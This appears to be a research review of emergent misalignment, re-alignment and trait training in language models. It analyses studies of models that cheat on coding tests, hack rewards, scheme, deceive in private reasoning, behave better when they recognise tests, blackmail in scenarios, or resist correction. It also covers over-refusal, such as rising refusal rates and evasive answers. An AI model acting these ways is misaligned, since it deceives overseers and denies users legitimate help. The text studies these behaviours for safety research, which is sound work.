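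A better test would combine three measurements. Researchers would measure the misalignment rate on neutral prompts, then the rate on prompts that resemble the bad data, and finally how much bad data it takes to misalign the model again. The last can be expressed as

relearning savings = 1 − (examples needed to misalign the model again / examples needed the first time).

A value of 0 means the model is as hard to misalign as it was originally, and a value near 1 means hardly any bad data is needed to bring the misalignment back. Suppose researchers call a model misaligned once 10% of its answers to neutral questions are misaligned, and the original model needed 3,000 bad examples to reach this point. All the numbers in the table are invented.

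| State of the repaired model | Misaligned on neutral prompts | Misaligned on prompts like the bad data | Examples to misalign again | Relearning savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully restored | 0% | 0% | 3,000 | 0 |
| only partly reset | 0% | 1% | 1,500 | 0.5 |
| misalignment tied to a known cue | 0% | 15% | 600 | 0.8 |
| misalignment tied to an unknown cue, or just below the surface | 0% | 0% | 600 | 0.8 |

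All four models would pass the usual test. The last would also pass a test with prompts that resemble the bad data, and only relearning would reveal a problem. But savings alone don't distinguish a partial reset from a hidden behavior, since in both cases the model becomes misaligned faster the second time, so the test needs those prompts as well.

Benign training could make a model easier or harder to misalign, even if the model had never been misaligned. Researchers would therefore need a control model that had received only the benign data. If this control became misaligned after 2,000 bad examples instead of 3,000, the savings in the last two rows would be 1 − 600/2,000, or 0.7. The second round should also use new examples, preferably on another subject. Otherwise the model might relearn particular insecure programs faster because it remembers them, which would be little evidence about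 its character. The good and bad answers should also be similar in length. Before Rao and colleagues corrected for length, their model would have had negative savings, and they might have concluded that re-alignment protects a model against later bad training.

Dubiński and colleagues measured the first two rates, and Rao and colleagues ran the training sequence for the third, but they used different models and data. Measuring all three rates in one experiment would require no new techniques.

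### A goal learned from documents

None of these repairs was tried on a model that had learned a goal from documents, as the model in the reward-model experiment had. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model is the closest case, because it was trained on documents before it learned to cheat, but those documents described ways to cheat rather than a goal.

Such a goal may be harder to reverse. In the reward-model experiment, the model learned a set of facts and a tendency to act on them. A few hundred good conversations about health or code might weaken the tendency, but they wouldn't contradict the facts. The model would still know, for instance, that reward models supposedly favor chocolate in recipes, and if the tendency came back, it could act on all of those facts again.

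Ordinary good data may not weaken the tendency much. Correct code is evidence that a model is not a saboteur, because saboteurs rarely write it. But a model with the goal of scoring highly would also give correct health advice, as long as it predicts that correct advice scores well. To count against that goal, the benign examples would have to include cases where the helpful reply differs from the high-scoring one, such as a recipe that leaves out chocolate even though adding it would raise the score. Researchers who invented the scoring biases can easily include such cases, but a developer whose model acquired the goal by accident might not know which ones to include.

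Hu and colleagues' experiment with documents about a cheating Claude provides some indirect evidence. Realistic training removed most of the visible effects, but the documents still influenced how the models reasoned once a later environment rewarded cheating. This resembles a relearning test and suggests that something outlasted the visible behavior, perhaps a goal or perhaps only a habit of imitating the Claude in the documents.

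On the other hand, if a few stray counterexamples made the held-out biases rarer in Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama model, as they suspect, then behavior based on documents can also be easy to suppress. One could test how much of the goal remains by re-aligning such a model on ordinary conversations, rewarding it again for exploiting a few of the biases, and measuring how quickly the others return. Giving the same reward to a model that had been trained on the documents but never rewarded for exploiting the biases would show how much of the speed came from knowledge alone.

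### What cheap repair means for good traits

If a couple of hundred examples can change a model's apparent character, a small amount of bad data might change it back. Rao and colleagues' cycles show that restored good behavior can be lost again. A developer who has just re-aligned a model should therefore be careful about the model's next training data. Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize checking that data used near the end of training is correct.

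One explanation of emergent misalignment makes good behavior look especially fragile. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares the probabilities that three versions of a model assign to a harmful answer. The version with assistant training gives the answer a low probability, which falls further as the answer becomes more unethical. The base model, without this training, and the version fine-tuned on insecure code both give it a much higher probability. The paper takes this as a sign that the insecure code weakened the assistant training and left the model closer to the base model. If that's right, good behavior is a fairly thin layer over the base model. But the comparison relies on a single question and answer, and Zhang and colleagues found that misaligned models and pretrained ones mostly misbehave on different questions.

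Rao and colleagues also found that the gradients, which determine how strongly each example changes the weights, were smaller during training on safe answers than on risky ones. They suggest that the model may be harder to misalign than to return to good behavior. This is weak evidence, because the difference in length could also have affected the gradients.

If the asymmetry is real, it probably arises because extensive earlier training had already built the assistant's character, so the benign examples only had to restore it. Emergent re-alignment would then be limited evidence about how to instill good traits. Although 200 examples can restore GPT-4o's usual behavior, they might not be enough to give a model a trait it never had. A new trait from a short fine-tune might also be easier to lose than the restored behavior, because much less training would have reinforced it. Developers would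 have to test separately whether the new trait withstands later harmful fine-tuning, particularly if they let customers fine-tune the model, because the model is then trained on the customers' data last.

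## Whether rewarding good traits in a few settings improves behavior in others

The re-alignment experiments returned misaligned models to roughly their usual behavior. Jagadeesh and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead tried to improve a model that already behaved normally. They rewarded good conduct in a small part of its reinforcement learning, then tested the model on subjects and tasks outside that part. Since training on bad health advice can make a model behave worse in general, training on good health advice might have the opposite effect. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that evidence of this initially surprised them and partly inspired the study.

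### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

The researchers began with descriptions of 15 beneficial traits. They describe truthfulness as keeping to the strongest claim the evidence supports. Metacognitive transparency means showing assumptions and uncertainty clearly enough for a person to check them. Corrigibility covers accepting correction or shutdown, preserving oversight and not manipulating people. Other traits concern fairness, imbalances of power and planning for what could go wrong. A few are closer to ordinary competence, such as giving short answers with a lot of practical value.

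A language model then wrote the training conversations, each based on one trait and one of 12 domains, including health, law, education, engineering and mathematics. For the trait of planning around risks, one conversation might be about taking a patient off a medication safely, and another about installing risky firmware in stages. The researchers steered the generator toward hard cases, with uncertain facts or conflicting interests, where a model couldn't do well just by refusing or being agreeable. The reward for each conversation was based on its own criteria for a good reply and its own list of failures to avoid.

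The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same computing power. The baseline trained only on a standard mixture of reinforcement learning tasks, while the other model trained on that mixture with 5% replaced by trait conversations. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the trait-trained model averaged 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. All seven traits were also in the training data, so the higher score mostly confirms that the training worked.

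### Results on other evaluations

The more informative results come from 53 evaluations independent of the trait data, covering deception, reward hacking, scheming (covertly working against what developers or users want), safety, health and mental health. The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of them, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not discuss which evaluations showed the significant losses.

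Many of the 53 evaluations are internal to OpenAI, so outside researchers can't easily check the total. But the model also improved on public benchmarks, including DeceptionBench, the honesty benchmark MASK, and AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment.

The gains are more surprising the more the evaluations differ from the training. One of the 15 traits is pursuing the real goal of a task without quietly breaking its rules, which is nearly the opposite of reward hacking. When a model trained on this trait cheats less on coding tests, it is applying a trained behavior to a new kind of task. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their evaluations may share underlying features with the traits. They regard this as part of their hypothesis that a fairly small number of tendencies may drive many kinds of aligned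 behavior.

They also trained two models on narrower data to check that the gains didn't come from overlap in subject matter. For the first, they removed all health and science conversations from the 5%. This model still improved on health and mental health evaluations, including some that use criteria written by physicians.

### Training on health conversations alone

The stricter test used only health conversations for the 5%, with rewards for beneficial behavior, and then measured behavior in other areas. This model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations. Fourteen of the gains and one loss were significant. The average gain was 11.3 percentage points, slightly more than in the main experiment, though the evaluations differed. Jagadeesh and colleagues give individual results for four of the 19 evaluations, all scored so that higher is better.

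| Evaluation | Baseline | Health conversations only | Gain | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | 3.7 points | p = 0.27 |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 | 4.3 points | q = 0.0086 |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | 26.4 points | q = 0.0027 |
| Avoiding deception in private reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | 6.8 points | q = 0.0047 |

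(A q-value is a p-value corrected for the number of comparisons.)

The gain on general misalignment could easily be due to chance, since a difference at least this large would appear about 27% of the time if the training had no effect. This is a little disappointing, because that evaluation is the closest of the four to the tests that first revealed emergent misalignment. But the baseline already scored 0.840, so good training had much less room to raise the score than bad training has to lower it.

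The health conversations covered one subject, but they may have rewarded behavior that applies to many. A model that learns to admit uncertainty about a drug has learned much of what it needs to admit that it can't solve a coding task. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models that learned to give wrong advice about car maintenance went on to recommend bank robbery, and those two behaviors are much less alike. The health result is good evidence that good behavior learned in one subject can carry over to others. It would be stronger evidence of a general good character if the researchers had rewarded only medical accuracy and the model had then cheated less at coding.

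The coding result also needs some caution. In a separate analysis of how easily a monitor can detect misconduct, Jagadeesh and colleagues found that the main trait-trained model and the baseline cheated on impossible coding tasks at about the same rate (49.7% and 47.3%). Yet on the impossible coding tasks evaluation in their refusal analysis, the main model scored 0.364 and the baseline 0.145. The two measures may define cheating differently, but the researchers do not explain the discrepancy.

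Two studies of related methods had mixed results. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. The model then cheated less on written tasks, but on one set of realistic coding tasks it cheated about as often as before. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models to have a risk-averse character, which carried over to a decision format not used in that training. On new kinds of problems, character training worked better than training directly on that format in two of the four models. Neither study used OpenAI's method, so neither confirms or refutes the health result, but they suggest that how far a trait spreads depends a lot on the model and the task.

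### Other explanations for the gains

The improvements could be due to luck, since Jagadeesh and colleagues don't report repeating any training run, and their error bars reflect variation among test samples, not among runs. But the main model and both narrower models improved, and three lucky runs would be quite a coincidence. The baseline could also have been unusually bad, which would make almost any other run look like an improvement, but a further control makes this unlikely.

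For that control, the researchers kept the trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore depended on the reward and not only on the conversations. The insecure code experiments similarly kept the code the same and changed only the request, but here changing the reward also changed which replies the model learned to give.

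The control doesn't show that the reward had to be about good character. The trait reward came with detailed criteria for each conversation, while a general helpfulness reward presumably gave less specific feedback. A model might become more careful in general because it has practiced meeting demanding criteria, whatever they are about. Training with equally detailed criteria for something morally neutral, such as clear writing, would test this.

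#### More refusals

A model can score well on many safety tests by declining to answer. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2% for the baseline. Its refusal rate in everyday chat stayed low but nearly doubled, from 1.5% to 2.7%. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the training made the model somewhat more conservative even in ordinary use.

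To remove the effect of refusals, they compared scores only on prompts that both models answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average. However, seven of the evaluations test the trained traits themselves. The average gain was about 0.20 on those seven and about 0.06 on the other 13. The gains were also uneven, as this selection shows.

| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait-trained | Gain where both answered |
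|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (a trained trait) | 5.9% | 10.0% | +0.202 |
| Impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Emotional reliance | 7.0% | 40.0% | +0.126 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% | 8.5% | +0.078 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Deception in private reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |

Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, since the trait-trained model did better on impossible coding tasks while refusing less. But when both models answered, it was no better on scheming or on deception in its private reasoning. These are among the behaviors developers most want such training to improve.

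Leaving out refused prompts may make the comparison somewhat unfair to the trait-trained model. If it refused mainly on prompts where the baseline behaved worst, the comparison would hide some real improvement. Refusing to take part in a deceptive plan can also be the right response. The medical refusals are harder to justify, because the trait-trained model refused 8.5% of the questions and the baseline refused fewer than 1%, although the trait-trained model gave better answers to the rest.

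#### Awareness of being tested

The trait training might also have taught the model to recognize tests and behave well in them. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues' main response is that 16 of the 53 evaluations use prompts from real user traffic, which should look less like tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these 16, by 3.6 percentage points on average.

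That is a smaller gain than on the other evaluations. If both published averages include every evaluation in their group, the mean gain on the remaining 37 is

(53 × 9.1 − 16 × 3.6) / 37 ≈ 11.5 percentage points,

or about three times as much. This is what one would expect if the model behaved better partly because it recognized tests. But ordinary users rarely try to provoke misconduct, so the baseline may have behaved well on most of the real prompts and left less room for improvement. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by rewriting some of the real prompts to look like tests without changing what they ask.

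Even if trait training greatly improved behavior on real prompts, the model might still be seeking reward. The late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested mostly kept its promises only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model that learns that graders reward honesty and caution could behave honestly and cautiously everywhere, including with real users, and so appear to have acquired those traits. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI argues that future models need to hold human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. To test whether trait training helps with this, researchers could give the trait-trained model Højmark and colleagues' documents, which claim that the grader prefers dishonest success, and check whether it remains honest.

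#### Higher capability scores

This training apparently didn't make the model less capable, and developers would be reluctant to use it if it did. The trait-trained model scored 76.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5% for the baseline. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic programming tasks, it scored 30.5%, compared with 23.4% for the baseline. Gains of 4.8 points in competition mathematics and 1.2 points in following instructions were not statistically significant.

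These scores suggest that the training did not harm the model's abilities, but they make the improvements in behavior harder to explain. A model that knows more will also make fewer factual errors in medical advice, so some of the gain on the health evaluations may reflect ability more than character. The researchers do not say why replacing 5% of the training data improved programming by 7 points. Perhaps a model less inclined to cheat during training learns more from its coding tasks. Training for a few of the traits also directly rewards general competence. Ability is a less plausible explanation for the gains on deceptive tool use, since a more capable model could also deceive more effectively.

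### Harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested how well the improvements hold up under pressure, which they call persistence. In one experiment, they began each conversation by telling the model to play a character, and averaged the scores over five health and mental health evaluations.

| Instruction | Baseline | Trait-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
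| Give inaccurate or misleading medical guidance | 0.144 | about 0.336 |
| Give disallowed mental health responses | 0.184 | about 0.423 |
| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | about 0.548 |

The harmful medical instruction lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. The difference was larger for the mental health instruction, which lowered the baseline's score by 0.211 and the trait-trained model's by 0.032. The helpful instruction raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the trait-trained model had not simply become worse at following instructions. This comparison is the study's best evidence of persistence, because the two models had the same amount of training and differed only in the 5%.

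Jagadeesh and colleagues say in their summary that the model also became harder to steer toward deception and reward hacking, but the five evaluations measure only health and mental health responses. The trait data included health conversations too. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with a model trained without those conversations, and to test it with instructions to cheat or deceive.

In the second experiment, they fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, a method earlier studies had used to produce emergent misalignment. They compared the trait-trained model with a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each score dropped after the harmful fine-tuning.

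| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse health advice, but the misconduct spread much less in the trait-trained model. This result would appeal to a developer who lets customers fine-tune its models. It is also consistent with the model having acquired a character that narrow training on bad behavior could not easily replace.

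However, the experiment can't show that the traits were responsible. Unlike the comparison model, the trait-trained model had gone through a long course of reinforcement learning, 5% of which rewarded the traits. The other 95% might account for all of the added resistance. For example, a lot of practice at solving problems correctly might make a model harder to shift with a little bad advice. Jagadeesh and colleagues say this themselves and call the evidence preliminary. To find out, they would need to fine-tune the standard baseline on the same bad advice. This would have taken fairly little extra work, since they had already trained that model for the rest of the study. Khursheed and colleagues mistakenly cite the result as a comparison with a baseline that had the same amount of training.

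Khursheed and colleagues' experiments give another reason to run this control. They trained models to follow a constitution, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for breaking its rules, either by answering harmful requests disguised as math problems or by cheating on coding tasks. The models learned both kinds of misconduct. The earlier training slowed their learning to answer harmful requests, but training on a constitution without the rule against harm slowed a model about as much, so the resistance did not come specifically from that rule. Some good behavior survived in other settings. For instance, after learning to cheat on coding tasks, the models still cheated less than the original model on a different kind of task, which was written.

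Directly rewarding misconduct is a harsher test than fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and gpt-oss-20b is a small model. Still, these results suggest that good traits may limit how far bad behavior spreads without preventing a model from learning it. Jagadeesh and colleagues' results fit this, because their trait-trained model's performance fell almost as much as the comparison model's on HealthBench but much less on the general evaluations.

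### Whether the gains come from one disposition

If good results on all these evaluations came from a single good disposition, models that did well on one should generally do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 alignment evaluations. For each pair of evaluations, they calculated the correlation between the two rankings of the models, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, and the average across pairs was 0.107.

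The average correlation between evaluations is higher than chance would produce. Randomly shuffling each evaluation's scores among the models almost always gave an average between −0.019 and 0.029. But the correlation is weak, and how models rank on one evaluation is usually a poor predictor of how they rank on another. Even two evaluations of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not correlate strongly.

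The first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation among models, accounted for 28.2% of the variation. The figure would be much higher if a single disposition determined all the scores. When the scores were shuffled, the first component still accounted for 15.3% to 20.8%, because with only 13 models some evaluations correlate by chance. When an evaluation was left out, a component calculated from the others predicted how the models ranked on it, with an average correlation of 0.288.

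Some of this shared structure reflects general ability. After the researchers adjusted for scores in science, mathematics and programming, the average correlation between evaluations fell from 0.107 to 0.063, though the first component's share stayed about the same. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that among models from the same organization, the correlation between capability and safety varies in sign and averages near zero. So ability is probably not the main link between the evaluations, but with 13 models it's hard to be sure.

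Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found that behaviors were much more closely related. They tested 24 models from nine companies on 37 behaviors, such as flattery, deception and accepting correction. The average correlation between behaviors was 0.54, and the first component accounted for 60.2% of the variation. They compare this component to the general factor in human intelligence tests.

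The difference may come largely from the method. Petrova and Burden used a single benchmark with one main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, so any stylistic bias in that judge could raise a model's scores on many behaviors at once. The OpenAI study used evaluations with different formats and graders. Petrova and Burden's models also varied more, from small open models to the best commercial ones, and their general factor correlated at 0.72 with a measure of capability. On the other hand, looking only at models from one company may hide a common factor, because those models have had similar training.

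Studies that combine separate benchmarks tend to find several factors. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzes 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 47% of the variation but fitted the data poorly, while three factors fitted well. One of the three was strictness about refusing, and another, based on TruthfulQA and a second benchmark, was almost independent of it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that even safety benchmarks with the same label do not consistently rank models in the same order, whereas capability benchmarks do. The paper adds that this doesn't make the benchmarks bad, since a concept such as safety may have several dimensions.

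This may help explain the OpenAI results, since the trait-trained model became both more truthful and more likely to refuse. If these tendencies are largely separate, the training changed at least two of them rather than strengthening a single one.

Correlations among existing models can only suggest what training will do, though. A company may introduce honesty training and stricter safety rules in the same release, and honesty and safety will then improve together even if neither affects the other. The training experiment is better evidence because the researchers changed the reward and many behaviors improved. But the reward in the main experiment covered 15 traits in 12 domains. Each trait could have improved a few closely related behaviors, which together would have produced gains on most of the 53 evaluations without any single underlying disposition. The health-only experiment narrowed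 the domains, but the researchers don't report one that rewarded only a single trait.

Such an experiment would be straightforward but expensive: researchers could train 15 models, each on a different trait, and measure all 15 traits in every model. If the traits came from a single disposition, training on any one of them would improve the others, whereas if they were separate habits, each model would improve mostly on the trait it was trained on. If traits improved in a few related groups, such as one for honesty and another for caution, that would suggest a character with several parts. This result would still be compatible with the persona selection model, which doesn't require all good traits to occur together.

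Corrigibility, or openness to correction, is an especially important trait. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that recent models were relatively weak in it and in metacognitive transparency. In the training experiment, the baseline scored 0.264 for corrigibility, its lowest score on the seven traits. The trait-trained model scored much higher, at 0.468, but this was still well below its average of 0.607 and its fairness score of 0.764. The corrigibility test may be harder, since each trait has its own conversations and criteria. Even so, these scores are no evidence that a model with other good traits becomes equally open to correction.

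Persistence could even work against corrigibility, because a model whose character resists harmful fine-tuning might also resist a developer's attempts to correct a mistake in that character. Jagadeesh and colleagues recognize part of this problem when they warn that training which entrenches good personas could also lock in bad ones. Their helpful prompts worked as well on the trait-trained model as on the baseline, which is encouraging, but the training had already rewarded the behavior those prompts were meant to produce. A more relevant test would be to fine-tune the model to change one of its trained traits for a legitimate reason, such as making it less cautious with qualified doctors, and see whether it needs more examples than the baseline.

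The training rewarded corrigibility directly, so the improvement can't show that rewarding other good traits also increases corrigibility. Leaving the corrigibility conversations out of the 5% and checking whether the score still rose would be a much clearer test.

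## Whether narrow ethical training and explanations give a model the intended character

Even if a model became more open to correction without training on corrigibility examples, its developer would still have to work out what it had learned, because a good reply usually has more than one possible explanation. Suppose a user asks how to ruin a coworker's reputation, and the assistant declines. It may care about the coworker, follow a rule against harassment, or do what it thinks its developer wants, and its reply could be the same in each case. But an assistant that does what its developer wants would help if the request came from the developer, and one that follows rules would help if no rule covered the harm.

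Most decent characters agree about easy cases, so on the persona selection model, easy examples do little to choose between them.

### One general principle or many specific ones

Researchers at Anthropic encountered this problem before anyone had described emergent misalignment. In their method, Constitutional AI, a language model compares pairs of replies using written principles, and its choices replace human ratings in training the reward model. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared two sets of principles. One targeted five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. The other contained nine wordings of the idea that an AI should do what is best for humanity.

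The most controlled comparison used the same questions and replies and changed only the principles. In a model with 175 billion parameters, the general principle worked nearly as well as the specific ones on some traits. It did worse on a stated desire for self-identity, where the reward model scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. The general principle was not effective on these traits in smaller models.

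Kundu and colleagues then trained an assistant with the general reward model. It became less likely to express a desire for power, survival or wealth, but it scored about the same as assistants trained in other ways on questions about accepting correction. It also answered "No" to almost every question about whether it would state a particular belief, including that people should welcome immigrants. The researchers explain that it was declining to have an opinion, not disagreeing. A version trained without helpfulness data became evasive after about 250 steps. It scored as the most harmless assistant on a measure that did not penalize evasiveness, but human raters whom the researchers had told to penalize evasiveness marked it down. Some of what the model learned from a principle about loving humanity therefore looks more like reticence.

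*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) repeats this research's related warning that a model interprets a phrase such as "good for humanity" using what it learned from its original training text, which may favor some perspectives in ways that are hard to detect before release.

### Four constitutions and two kinds of harm

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether good examples also teach a model the ethical outlook behind them. They first trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, only to be helpful. They then wrote four constitutions of ten articles each. Under the consequentialist constitution, the assistant judges acts by their results; under the deontological one, by duties that hold whatever the results; and under the virtue-ethical one, by excellence of character and judgment. Under the subordinate constitution,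 it pursues goals that humans set for it.

To create the safety examples, a much larger model used one constitution to criticize the helpful-only model's replies to harmful requests, and rewrote them over three rounds. Each model trained on 500 of these examples and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The safety examples in the broad datasets covered many kinds of harm, while those in each narrow dataset covered only harassment or only illegal acts. The researchers also removed anything about chemical or biological harm from the harassment data, and misinformation from the illegal-acts data, so they could test the models on a kind of harm that their safety examples didn't cover.

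The test used 240 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Each model answered every request five times, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answers were harmful.

| Constitution | All harms, broad training | All harms, harassment only | All harms, illegal acts only | Chemical and biological harm, harassment only | Misinformation, illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
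| Virtue-ethical | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% | 44.3% | 13.3% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% | 36.7% | 15.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 31.9% | 24.4% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% | 44.3% | 28.9% |
| Helpful-only model | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 97.6% | 90.7% |

Every narrow dataset made the model much safer, including on the held-out kind of harm. But after training on harassment alone, the four models still gave harmful answers to 32% to 44% of the chemical and biological requests, compared with 8% to 14% after broad training.

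The ranking of the constitutions also changed with the training data. The virtue-ethical model was the safest overall after broad training, but the consequentialist one was the safest after training on harassment. On misinformation, the virtue-ethical, deontological and consequentialist models had similar harm rates of 3% to 5% after broad training, but the consequentialist model was clearly worse than the other two after training on illegal acts alone. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should choose an ethical outlook partly by how well it carries over to unfamiliar cases.

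That seems sensible, but these rankings are weak evidence about which outlook to choose. The consequentialist model led by only 3.5 points after harassment training, and it came third overall after training on illegal acts. The researchers describe only one trained model per condition. They also treat five answers to the same request as independent in their significance tests, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

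The test also largely rewards refusal, since the judge counted refusing, redirecting or giving a warning as safe. A model that had learned only to refuse would do very well. The researchers don't report testing how often their models refused harmless requests. They also didn't train a model on 500 refusals that gave no ethical reasons, which would have shown how much the constitutions contributed.

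### What the models said about ethics

Del Pinal and colleagues looked for more than refusal by asking each model whether it would make each of 360 statements about duty, overall happiness, virtue, and deference to authority. For about half of the statements, disagreeing was the answer that fitted the outlook. The table shows how often the models gave the fitting answer.

| Model | Duty | Overall happiness | Virtue | Deference |
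|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 63% | 61% | 93% | 57% |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 32% | 84% | 76% | 38% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 96% | 35% | 89% | 53% |
| Virtue-ethical, harassment only | 65% | 47% | 95% | 47% |
| Subordinate, harassment only | 79% | 60% | 89% | 68% |
| Subordinate, broad | 30% | 25% | 42% | 33% |

The consequentialist and deontological models each moved toward their own outlook and away from the other's. The virtue-ethical result is not very informative, because the helpful-only model already agreed with 93% of the statements about virtue.

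Del Pinal and colleagues argue that the models had therefore learned distinct ethical personas, and that training had done more than bring out a generic good assistant. The results do show that something specific to each constitution carried over from harmful requests to general questions about ethics. But the training replies had stated the theories quite openly. When the user asked how to ruin a coworker's reputation, the deontological reply referred to categorical prohibitions and to using people merely as means. A model could learn to refuse harmful requests and, separately, to talk like a Kantian, and it would then do well on both tests even if considerations of duty never determined its behavior.

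The judge also had difficulty telling an outlook from the reasons for it. When the harassment-trained consequentialist model said that listening to superiors generally leads to good results, though the principle should be applied flexibly, the judge counted this as deference. But when the same model endorsed developing virtues because it leads to good results, the judge counted that as disagreeing with virtue ethics. A more informative test would avoid mentioning ethics and give the models practical choices on which the theories disagree, such as whether to break a promise in order to help more people.

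### The subordinate constitution

The subordinate constitution, which draws on Aristotle's account of the natural slave, comes closest of the four to requiring corrigibility. Under it, the assistant accepts the user's guidance, obeys "lawful and reasoned commands", leaves ultimate goals to humans and supports a hierarchy with humanity at the top. But no article covers shutdown, reporting errors or protecting monitoring. It also gives authority to the user, whereas a corrigible model would need to distinguish the people responsible for overseeing it from anyone else who gives it an order.

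The subordinate models had the highest overall harm rates, possibly because an assistant that defers to users has less reason to refuse them. Even after training on 500 examples about harassment, the subordinate model gave harmful answers to 17% of harassment requests, compared with at most 4% for the other three, though there were only 21 of these requests.

The training replies may also have been less clear. In the coworker example, the subordinate reply calls the plan dishonest and suggests talking to a manager, but doesn't mention authority. The criticism that led to this reply included the claim that the user had not expressed a wish to ruin anyone's reputation, although the user had just asked how to do it. Other examples presumably expressed subordination more openly, since the trained model later wrote that listening to superiors reflects the proper hierarchy.

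On the questionnaire, the harassment-trained subordinate model agreed with deference 12 points more often than the helpful-only model, a difference of seven statements out of 60. Its agreement with duty rose more, by 16 points. The broadly trained version hedged on about 62% of the deference statements and explicitly disagreed with only 5%. Del Pinal and colleagues take the 5% as partial evidence of the expected persona, but the model also disagreed with at most 2% of the statements about each of the other outlooks. They acknowledge that it had, in a sense, learned to hedge instead of endorsing authority.

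Their summary measure illustrates the difficulty:

voice = change on the model's own outlook − average change on the other three

The broad subordinate model's agreement with deference fell by 23 points. Its score of +16.7 points suggests a move toward deference, but is positive only because its agreement with the other outlooks fell more, by an average of 40 points.

The harm rates are an even worse guide to corrigibility. The virtue-ethical constitution, which produced the lowest harm rate after broad training, puts the assistant's own judgment above obedience and describes the assistant's ultimate good as its own rational flourishing. In the model trained on this constitution, agreement with deference fell from 57% to 45%. A developer who chose a constitution by its HarmBench score could therefore end up with a model that is less willing to accept correction.

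### Training on reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misconduct was still 15% after training on demonstrations in scenarios like the test. Kutasov and colleagues then generated better replies for the same scenarios by adding instructions to the prompt, such as to be honest or to leave important decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training, which is the opposite of inoculation prompting. The assistant declined the unethical option in both the old and new replies, but the new ones spent more time on its ethical obligations. Training on replies generated with the best instructions reduced misconduct to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

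A dataset of advice conversations worked just as well with 3 million tokens, about 1/28 as many. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The assistant only gives advice, whereas in the tests it has to use tools and act for itself.

Training on advice also carried over better to other tests. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on an automated assessment of many kinds of misconduct, while training on scenarios like the blackmail test did not improve results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios before release, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

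Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, and the results suggest that demonstrations alone are a poor way to teach a principle. But the experiments don't isolate the effect of the reasons. In the final step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution as closely as possible. Misconduct was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. Rewriting can change the recommendation, tone and level of detail as well as the explanation. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers could keep the recommendations and length the same and replace the ethical explanations with practical ones.

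It is also unclear which trait the advice teaches. In a conversation the researchers picked at random, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defense should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, saying that it doesn't know the grid well enough and that operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should decide. A model trained on this answer could learn to respect human oversight, to be modest about its knowledge, or simply to avoid committing itself. The instructions that worked best for the earlier dataset similarly combined transparency, honesty, respect for rules and deference, so their success can't be attributed to deference alone.

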